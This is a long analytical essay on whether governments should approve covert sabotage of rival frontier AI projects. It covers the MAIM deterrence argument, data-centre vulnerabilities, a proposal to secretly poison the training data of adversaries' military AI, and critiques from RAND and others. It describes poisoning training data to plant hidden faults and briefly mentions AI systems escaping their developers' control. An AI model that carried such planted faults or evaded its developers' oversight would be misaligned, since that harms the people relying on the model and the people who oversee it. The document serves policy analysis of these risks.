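# Approving covert sabotage of foreign AI infrastructure, and the weight of precedent

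## What covert sabotage of AI infrastructure is

In covert sabotage of AI infrastructure, a government deliberately damages or degrades the equipment, data or work behind another country's AI systems while hiding its own role. The idea gained attention through *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers would sooner disable a rival's most advanced AI project than let it win a decisive lead. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. The target would be a frontier AI project, an effort to build a model at least as capable as any yet built.

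### How a frontier model is made, and where

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with weights that produce nonsense, and a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. This process, called a training run, takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, looked at 13 notable models from 2025 with known training times. The median was 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, and the longest was 3,240 hours. Developers have become more secretive, so these figures may not be typical of the largest projects.

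A training run needs constant electricity, which the chips turn into heat. According to Clancy and Naugle, server racks that draw more than about 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. The run also needs good data and a few people who know how to manage one of this size.

During a training run, developers save copies of the partly trained model at intervals, so a crash loses only the work done since the last copy. This limits what a saboteur gains by stopping a run. If a copy survives, the developer can repair the site or find another and resume training. Destroying chips or electrical transformers causes a bigger loss because replacements must be made and installed. If sabotage introduces a fault that nobody notices, the fault can pass into every later copy, and the developer may discover it only when the finished model performs poorly.

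The chips in a run have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts neighbouring buildings under one owner or operator as a single data centre, usually if they lie within about 10 kilometres of each other. The biggest of these sites use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts; San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (entry of October 28, 2026) lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 618 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to 764,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

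Such places are hard to hide. Epoch AI compiles its figures from satellite images, building permits and other open sources, though outside estimates are rough. Two of its pages put the same site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946 and 1,246 megawatts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a whole cluster offline. Developers have some freedom over where to train, because a training run, unlike a service that answers users' questions, doesn't need to be near its users. They lose most of that freedom once they have spent tens of billions of dollars on a building and its grid connection.

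AI computing capacity is only partly concentrated in large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites in the database at launch held about 15% of the world's total. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over several distant sites. Clancy and Naugle reproduce an estimate that networks of data centres could support training runs at least as large as a single campus can. Targets also differ in size between countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

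Clancy and Naugle turn this dependence on physical inputs into a model of rivalry between states. So far it is a diagram of causes and effects, without a simulation. Its smallest unit is a cabinet of 32 chips with the electricity and water it needs. Cabinets make up data centres, and data centres make up a country's total computing power, which they treat as the basis of its national power in AI. As a country grows, it runs short of some input and invests to close the gap, but the new capacity arrives after a delay that depends on the input. A shortage of electricity or water can therefore stall a country that has plenty of chips.

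The same diagram applies to both sides. Each state tries to loosen its own limits and tighten its rival's, through physical attack, cyber operations, economic pressure, propaganda or diplomacy. This would make the most damaging target whatever the rival is already short of and slowest to replace, which may not be the chips. But the model can't predict how large the damage would be. Clancy and Naugle call their forecasts notional, and they leave poisoned training data and compromised chip supplies for later work, although Hendrycks and colleagues treat tampering with data and with chip factories as typical covert sabotage. The study is good evidence that security researchers now regard data centres as strategic targets, but much weaker evidence about what an attack on one would achieve.

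### Spying, sabotage and open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways of interfering with a rival's project by severity, as steps on an escalation ladder. The table lists their five steps; the last column is inferred from their descriptions.

| Step | What the state does | What the rival is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Often nothing |
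| Covert sabotage | Degrades the training run, the data or the chips | Weak results or frequent faults without a clear cause |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts a data centre, its cooling or its power supply through computer networks | An obvious attack |
| Physical strike | Hits a data centre or its power plant with weapons | Visible destruction |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Open conflict |

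They offer the ladder as an example, and they think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They put the theft of a model's weights on the same step as covert sabotage, which is odd because copying the weights gives the thief a copy without damaging the owner's model. Theft fits better with espionage, and Brookings lists it separately from sabotage.

The words "covert" and "overt" also pose a problem, as a made-up case shows. Suppose that sabotage makes the cooling at a data centre fail and stops a training run for a month. The same month is lost whether the operation is clandestine, covert or open. If the operators blame a faulty pump and never suspect an intruder, the operation was clandestine, because its existence stayed hidden. If they find signs of tampering and suspect a foreign government, which denies everything, the operation is no longer clandestine but is still covert, because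 the sponsor has not acknowledged its role. If that government announces that it stopped the run and would do so again, the operation is open.

Hendrycks and colleagues call a cyberattack overt when it visibly disrupts the project, whether or not anyone admits to it. An obvious attack that no government acknowledges is therefore overt on their ladder but covert if the test is acknowledgement, and so is an unexplained explosion at a power plant. If covert means unacknowledged, covert sabotage includes their second step and can extend to the third and fourth. This wider definition is more useful to a government deciding whether to approve an operation, because an official who orders secret sabotage has to expect that the victim may notice it.

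### What is publicly known

News searches up to November 2026 found no government that has admitted to covertly sabotaging a frontier AI project or been credibly accused of it. Several known events are similar in one respect but different in another.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of AI work. But the strikes were acts of war, and Iranian state media explained the reasons for them. The same think tank recounts a 2024 claim by hackers associated with Ukraine's security service that they had virtually destroyed a Russian data centre. This claimed attack also took place in wartime, and the hackers named military, energy and telecommunications operators as the data centre's users, but no AI developers.

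The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon is a peacetime case. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported with high confidence that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. Data centres depend on such networks. But access is only preparation for sabotage, and the agency's warning was about critical services in general.

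In October 2026, the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in an executive conference room. The case is the subject of Leavy's *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (2026). Planting such a device is spying rather than sabotage because it damages nothing.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no sabotage has happened. The American Security Project notes that American data centres have no general duty to report physical intrusions and that the authorities and the public rarely hear of them. Training runs also go wrong without sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the results are hard to predict even when the software has no faults, which gives a saboteur cover. The public record doesn't prove that states already restrain one another through sabotage, either. When Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM describes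 the present situation, they are arguing from how vulnerable the projects are, without a known case of a state exploiting that vulnerability.

### Campaigns against data-centre construction

The more prominent accusations of 2026 concern propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on June 10, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company had banned. People used one cluster to produce comments and images blaming new data centres for American families' electricity bills. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients, and that their posts drew little or no genuine response. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the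 research and rejected what it called groundless attacks, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

On the day of OpenAI's report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party were behind the opposition to data centres. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) reports both his letter and an Ipsos poll in which 64% of Americans opposed rapid construction. A campaign that hardly anyone responded to is a poor explanation for such widespread opposition, and Cotton acknowledged that people had valid concerns about energy costs.

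Propaganda of this sort may well be covert action, since that term covers any operation to influence conditions abroad while the sponsoring government stays hidden. But it is not sabotage, because it breaks no equipment and corrupts no data. If it slows a data centre at all, it does so by changing what voters and officials decide. Clancy and Naugle count information operations among the ways to degrade a rival's AI. That is reasonable in a list of everything that might slow a country down, but the list would be a dangerous guide to what deserves retaliation, because a government that treated a comic strip about electricity prices as an attack on its AI programme would have an excuse to sabotage almost any other country's.

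### Where opinion divides

A government considering covert sabotage of a frontier AI project would have no public example to learn from. People disagree about whether governments should approve it. Some, including Hendrycks and colleagues, want states to prepare for sabotage and be willing to use it against a project that threatens to give one country a monopoly of power. Others think governments should not approve such operations. Others take a middle position and would accept sabotage only as a penalty for a state that breaks limits on AI development it had agreed to.

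The camps disagree on several practical and legal questions. One is how much evidence a government needs of what its rival is building. Another is how much sabotage would achieve, because a delay of a few weeks is hard to justify at any serious risk. They also disagree about whether a president or prime minister could approve the operation alone or would need the consent of others, and whether international law allows it at all. The remaining questions are whether the victim would escalate and whether uninvolved governments would treat the operation as a precedent for their own sabotage.

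## The case for authorising sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their case on how governments act when they fear for their survival. Hendrycks later replied to their critics with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. A US Army lawyer has separately argued for corrupting the data behind enemy military AI, and a Washington think tank wants officials to rehearse the decision to intervene against a rival. These proposals have different targets, and supporting one doesn't imply supporting the others.

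### Why a rival's success and its failure both look dangerous

The argument begins with a scenario in which only one state has superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that such a state could develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, such as missile defences, new kinds of drone and far more destructive cyberweapons. They are less concerned about any one of these weapons than about how quickly the state could produce the next. It might even escape nuclear deterrence, which protects other powers only as long as an attacker has to fear nuclear retaliation. Promises wouldn't help much. In their example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its system was for peaceful purposes.

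The leader might instead lose control of the AI it had built. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a danger to every state, and Hendrycks and Khoja think even the leader's allies would have good reason to worry.

A government leading in AI would find it hard to reassure rivals who fear both an accident and domination. Proving that its engineers had the system under firm control could calm fears of an accident, but would also deepen the fear of domination. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or fail.

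The fear of domination also depends on one state pulling far ahead. Two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted this would happen because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research themselves, could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, and OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations, so their words are weak evidence that a recursion would go that fast. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires only that a government can't rest its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

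### Why sabotage looks feasible

The next premise is that a large AI project is easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would take time and effort that it would rather put into the race.

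An AI project may be hard to delay even if it is easy to damage. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an online essay, models how long military strikes on computing power would delay a country's AI development. The model varies how much of the country's computing power the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply, whether the strikes continue, and whether the country moves its surviving chips into its leading project. Moving the chips could undo much of the attack's effect. If the leading project used a fifth of the country's chips and the attack destroyed half of all its chips, the country could still give the project as many as before if it was willing to take them from other users.

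Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, or threaten to, because they have the motive and the opportunity. This prediction is a reason to approve an operation only if sabotage would leave the country safer than waiting.

To take some invented numbers, suppose an official puts the chance that a rival's project ends in catastrophe at 10%. Sabotage would cut this to 5% but carry a 1% chance of starting an equally terrible war, so approval would lower the total danger to about 6%. Now suppose the rival can restart from a saved copy of its model, and sabotage would cut the original danger only to 9.5%. With the risk of war added, approval would raise the total danger from 10% to about 10.5%. The catastrophe is just as bad in both cases, so the decision depends on how far sabotage would lower the danger. An official could therefore accept everything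 that Hendrycks and colleagues say about superintelligence and still refuse to approve the operation.

### Whether the authors advocate attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a deterrence dynamic and do not advocate attacks, but their wording varies on whether states carry out sabotage or only threaten it. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes rivals meeting a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an online summary of the argument, describes states that "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In a later version of the paper, states threaten sabotage as a deterrent. The change matters because a threat that works makes sabotage unnecessary.

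Hendrycks and Khoja mostly recommend diplomacy. They propose talks between several countries about red lines, the acts that would provoke sabotage. They also want states to tie any disruption to concrete national security interests, agree on ways of inspecting one another's projects, and set out an escalation ladder so that a rival knows what to expect. They hope only to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

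They also advise governments not to protect AI projects against sabotage so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. A government that followed this advice would have to leave its country's most valuable AI projects vulnerable to its rivals, and accept that those rivals might one day attack them for the same reasons.

But a threat of sabotage is credible only if the government has already gained access to the target, has prepared the operation and is willing to approve it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say when they would want that approval. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation of AI on their own, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". That is a judgement about what a government should do. The disclaimer is fair for present projects, since they call for no attack on any of them, but it doesn't fit their position on this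 future case, in which they support sabotage if threats and lesser measures fail.

### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja define an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research of 2025. They chose it because it seems to them the most likely route to both dangers. It could move too fast for other countries to keep up, and AI systems would design their own successors with hardly any human oversight.

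Recursion, meaning fully automated AI research, is a better red line than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Proponents of the recursion red line dismiss AGI as too vacuous a threshold to shape a rival's expectations. Recursion is an activity, so a state could give it up and still build and sell other AI systems. But the word "fully" leaves a loophole, because a company whose AI systems ran nearly all of its research could keep a few people to sign off on experiments and then deny that it had crossed the line.

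David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it proves faster, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider safety margin. But the further the line lies from superintelligence, the more ordinary the research it forbids and the harder it becomes to call sabotage self-defence, a drawback Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss.

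Advocates of authorising sabotage don't think that red lines have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have had no reason to attack the grid in peacetime. The threat also didn't stop Volt Typhoon from keeping access to American energy networks for years. If vague threats over AI worked the same way, a rival might hold back from a final bid for superintelligence while preparing everything it needed for one.

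### Sabotage as self-defence

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is what is coercive, and that a state threatening to disrupt such a project is trying to preserve a balance of power. They call the threat proportionate because a successful bid for dominance could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give.

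Some advocates of sabotage admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change once security officials understand the danger, much as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became doctrine. They may be right, but the first government to approve an operation would have to defend its decision before other countries had accepted this view.

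Their answer on escalation has a similar weakness. Critics warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without some structure for deterrence, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. This is a good reason to negotiate rules in advance but a poor one to approve a particular operation, because approving it adds to the danger, however tense relations already were.

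The self-defence argument is also why Hendrycks and Khoja think secrecy is no obstacle to deterrence. Mutual assured destruction works by retaliation, so the victim of a nuclear attack has to know whom to strike back at. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival succeeds, and its only purpose is to stop the project. They therefore say that the threat can deter even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but those efforts included open bombing in June 2025, so they provide little evidence about whether secret sabotage deters.

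Advocates of sabotage also want it to send a message. They argue that states should begin with mild interventions that show rising discomfort, and that a state can use an early one to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A clandestine operation can't do this, because the rival's engineers would take the damage for an ordinary fault and repair it. A government that wants to warn a rival has to let the rival suspect sabotage, and probably has to say in private what it objects to. It then loses much of the protection from retaliation that secrecy was supposed to give. Before approving an operation, an official would need to know whether it was meant to warn the rival or only to delay it, because the two aims need different degrees of secrecy.

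Rehman and colleagues also asked why a rival would give in, when halting its project would leave it about as badly off as having someone wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressure helps even against a determined rival, which might choose safer research methods or else have to spend heavily on protection. They add that if the rival hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate through several rounds of escalation, other states would have ample proof of hostile intent and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Yet a company might harden its data centres against thieves, or against the sabotage that the other side has threatened. A government that reads such defences as proof of aggression could easily persuade itself that a stronger attack is justified.

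### Corrupting the data of military AI

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in his own name, proposes something narrower in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by West Point's Lieber Institute. He wants the United States to secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI in peacetime, so that the systems make mistakes when they reach a battlefield. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles, or a reconnaissance system might misread terrain.

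Conti argues that US law already allows such an operation as covert action. The president would have to approve it in a written finding, and Congress would have to receive notice. He also cites a Defense Department manual that permits some intelligence activities against foreign military technology, though he acknowledges that it names no specific cyber techniques. He points to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which an intelligence agency led with military support, as an example of how to divide the work. The raid is a reasonable model for how agencies could work together, but it offers no guide to keeping an operation secret for years inside another country's weapons, because President Obama announced it the same night.

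Conti then borrows three principles from the law of armed conflict. He doesn't claim that they bind the United States in peacetime. He offers them as guides that would keep an operation defensible, both then and if war later broke out:

- **Distinction** separates military from civilian targets. Conti would corrupt only systems for tasks such as reconnaissance, targeting and command, and would leave alone those that support civilian infrastructure.
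- **Proportionality** forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Because a corrupted weapon might hit the wrong people, he wants the fault to appear only in clearly defined military situations.
- **Necessity**, as he uses it, requires a concrete military advantage. He warns planners not to promise that bad data will ensure mistakes, since it may only make them more likely.

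Keeping to the first of these would be harder than Conti makes it sound. He suggests reaching the data through foreign laboratories, academic institutions, military contractors or stores of training data. Civilians work in some of these places, and civilian systems may be trained on the same data. An operation aimed only at an army's targeting software could therefore damage a medical or traffic system.

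Conti acknowledges other risks. Adversaries could do the same to American systems, which he considers particularly vulnerable because they rely on open, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might also keep using a weapon it knew to be faulty, then blame the United States if the weapon killed civilians and investigators found signs of tampering. He accepts that such operations could erode trust in AI worldwide, but he thinks national security and the safety of American troops justify them.

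Conti's argument doesn't extend easily to a frontier AI project. Such a project usually belongs to a private company, and its model may write software, answer medical questions and help with school work as well as serve an army. The obstacle is Conti's own guides rather than the statute, which covers political and economic conditions abroad as well as military ones. Conti wants a fault that appears only in combat, but a saboteur who wants to stop a recursion has to disable the whole project, including its civilian uses. To bring a frontier project within Conti's limits, a government would have to show that the project was itself a military system. Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to show this. They argue instead from what a civilian project might later give its government the power to do.

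### The report behind the headlines about bombing China

In early September 2026, several news outlets wrote that a former Obama administration official wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres. They were referring to Jacob Stokes and the report *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on August 27. Stokes had served on then-Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

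Stokes makes nine recommendations. The one closest to what the headlines reported is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how to intervene against a rival's AGI project. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI, which is espionage rather than sabotage. At an online event on September 3, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He wants the government to prepare for a decision, but doesn't recommend that it sabotage or bomb anything now.

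Most of the alarming quotations come from a passage where Stokes discusses what a "laggard state" might do when its rival is ahead. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* puts "the US should" before the same words. The quotation starts at "try", so both reporters supplied the verb before it. "Could" fits the passage better, because Stokes is listing options, and he presents missiles and bombs as the last, most dangerous and most likely to escalate.

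Stokes treats infiltration and cyberattack, which can be covert, differently from bombing. He writes that bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed, but he thinks a cyberattack on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, his reason is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. That is true of much spying and disruption, but it is less convincing for an attack on a project that the victim believes will decide its future.

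Stokes sets only loose conditions for action. He has in mind a situation in which China is reaching AGI first, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough at a Chinese company. He leaves the questions of what evidence would justify action, and when to act, to be settled in the exercise and by the agencies. CNAS therefore offers officials a way to prepare but very little guidance on whether to approve an operation.

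The report still provoked an angry response in Beijing. Stokes had proposed a rehearsal, but Chinese readers took it as a plan for air strikes. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington. State media have their own reasons to read an American think tank harshly, so the commentary may be poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe. But it is a warning for anyone who hopes that public discussion of red lines will make a government's intentions clearer.

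### When these authors would approve an operation

Hendrycks and Khoja would require a threat to national survival, which in practice means a rival that has begun a recursion or is about to. They also imply that the government should make its objections known, ask for transparency and try milder measures before turning to more severe ones. Conti would require a military system as the target, a concrete advantage, limits on harm to civilians, a presidential finding and notice to Congress. The table applies both sets of conditions to hypothetical cases. Its answers are inferences from these arguments.

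| Case | Hendrycks and Khoja | Conti, for the Lieber Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company trains a new commercial model, and people direct the research | Spy and prepare, but don't sabotage | No, because the system is civilian |
| A company's AI systems begin to build their successors on their own | Yes, starting with milder measures if there is time | No, unless the project is a military system |
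| An army trains software to choose targets | No, unless it forms part of a bid for total dominance | Yes, if the operation meets all his conditions |
| A state hardens its data centres and refuses talks after repeated warnings | Stronger action becomes easier to justify | Makes no difference to what counts as a target |

The second case matters most for a frontier AI project, and there the two arguments lead to opposite conclusions. A government that wanted to approve such an operation couldn't simply combine the urgency of MAIM with the legal restraint of Conti's proposal, because that restraint would rule out the target.

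Their conditions also leave large gaps. Hendrycks and Khoja don't say which official should give approval, or whether a legislature should have a say. Neither they nor Conti says how long an operation must delay the rival's project to be worth its risks, or how sure a government must be that it has understood that project. Stokes does want agencies to work on the question of evidence before a crisis, while they still have time to disagree.

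## The case against authorising sabotage

Most of MAIM's published critics object to a standing threat to sabotage other states' AI projects, rather than to every act of sabotage. They argue that such a threat would make war more likely without reliably stopping anyone from building superintelligence. If they are right, an official can't defend an operation as part of a system that keeps the peace, because no such system exists. The official would have to show that the operation's own benefits justify its risks.

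### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The most detailed comparison is in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which Wildeford and Delaney wrote at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They treat MAIM only as a prediction of what states will do, because they couldn't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues also meant it as advice.

In their account, nuclear deterrence rests on seven conditions. Together these make it almost certain that a country launching nuclear weapons would suffer devastating retaliation, so no country launches them. The table shows how they think each condition fares when countries compete over AI.

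| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red lines | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to act |
| Visibility | The victim sees the missiles coming | Developers may hide data centres, and outsiders struggle to judge what a model can do |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI could help an attacker imitate another country's methods |
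| Surviving retaliation | Enough weapons survive to strike back | Unclear |
| Reliability of the strike | Defences can't stop the reply | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move |
| Control | Weapons stay inert until somebody launches them | An AI system may escape its developers' control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Few governments think in these terms yet |

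Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven conditions. They think MAIM fails on four (red lines, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and call the other three doubtful. But a difference from nuclear deterrence matters only if MAIM needs the condition it lacks.

MAIM depends little on surviving retaliation, because a state practising it acts first. In a reply beneath the article, a defender of MAIM complained that Wildeford and Delaney seemed to picture one country's AI attacking another's. The claim behind MAIM is only that each side's projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and a country that has lost a data centre can still wreck another country's.

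The defender gave much the same answer on attribution, adding that a missile strike on an AI project is easy to trace. That doesn't apply to covert sabotage, which depends on hiding the sponsor. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that an untraceable threat still deters, but a victim who can't identify the attacker may hit back at the wrong country. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later and more balanced essay, Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it can't otherwise compete. If Russia did so, Washington might well blame Beijing. Diplomacy can't solve this problem, because a saboteur who made attribution easy would no longer be acting covertly.

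The risk of losing control of AI hardly counts against sabotage. Unlike a stored warhead, a runaway AI project may be unsafe to leave alone, which gives other states a further reason to stop it. The lack of shared understanding seems fixable, since governments can explain their fears to one another. If the first operation came before they had done so, the target would probably see it as unprovoked.

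Problems with red lines are harder to fix. Wildeford and Delaney expect a developer to advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. The defender answered that outsiders could detect and disrupt an intelligence recursion in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that acting so late leaves little margin for error, because AI systems that write ordinary software are already close to the forbidden activity. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could watch those activities, but a line there would restrict much of today's AI industry.

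Delaney has since accepted that a vague line can deter. He observes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if nothing happened to intruders. But a vague line gives little help to the official who has to approve an operation, because that official must still decide that this month's progress, which looks much like last month's, crosses the line.

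Inspections could improve visibility, and the defender agreed that poor visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe rivals' AI projects. MIRI adds that their remedy is circular. They want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but a rival has little reason to fear that threat unless the other side can already see when it crosses the line.

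Sabotage may not reliably stop a rival's project, and this weakness looks fatal. MIRI doubts that a state which expected superintelligence to decide its survival would give up its project for fear of a delay. Theorists call sabotage deterrence by denial, because it discourages a project by making it likely to fail. If sabotage only slows the project, the state making the threat has to turn to deterrence by punishment, which means attacking other things its rival values and brings back the danger of a wider war.

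The defender conceded that the uncertainty would eventually need attention, but thought it wasn't a problem while security was terrible and frontier data centres were few. This is a fair answer for a single operation against a poorly protected project, but a weak basis for a lasting system, because the threat of sabotage gives developers a reason to improve their security.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the threat of retaliation can deter the saboteur. By their account, the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such warnings deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they should also discourage a Chinese leader from approving a cyberattack on an American AI project. The leader might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. A small disruption that passes for a fault would carry much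 less risk of retaliation, but it is also the least likely to stop a determined rival.

### RAND's fear of a hair trigger

Three analysts at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, answered Hendrycks and colleagues the same month their paper appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) judged the proposal by whether the United States and China could compete safely under it. Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

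The first objection is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a persuasive argument against trying to stop a country's whole AI effort. It is less persuasive against a covert operation targeting one leading project, which might depend on a handful of sites, though others could later take over the work.

They also doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. And they think the threat of sabotage would backfire by giving the leading state a reason to hurry, since it could probably block an attack once it reached superintelligence.

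They worry most about how this would affect both sides' judgement. They foresee each government studying the other's laboratories with near-paranoid attention, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Suppose an American analyst wrongly reports that a Chinese company has handed all its research over to AI. The mistake might lead to a larger research budget in an ordinary rivalry, but under MAIM it could lead to a request for sabotage. Knowing this, Chinese officials would have to treat every American suspicion as a possible attack.

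Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right to blame such dangers on the AI race rather than on MAIM, since frightened governments may attack whatever their doctrine is. But a government can be in the race without keeping an operation ready and officials waiting for a signal to approve it. Those preparations shorten the time between a false report and an attack.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Each could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so each could wait when the evidence was unclear. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its only chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics shouldn't judge a policy of pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. Yet Mazarr's point doesn't depend on whether MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence. States will attack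 on doubtful evidence more often under a policy that makes waiting risky than under one that lets them wait safely.

### How likely the emergency is

The case for sabotage is weaker if no country is likely to pull decisively ahead. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model's weights if it wanted them. The defender, like Hendrycks and Khoja, thought a recursion could still open a decisive gap.

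Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps. It would be strong in some fields and weak in others, and its discoveries would take years to test and manufacture, so no single moment would give one country control over the rest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that AGI won't enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack in advance and that the defender could use decoys, disconnected networks and other ways of delivering its weapons.

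These are forecasts, and Mazarr admits that one profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change leaders' behaviour. Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, warns in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike was technically impossible. This warning helps the case against sabotage more than the case for it, because it means a government could approve an operation in good faith against a danger that didn't exist.

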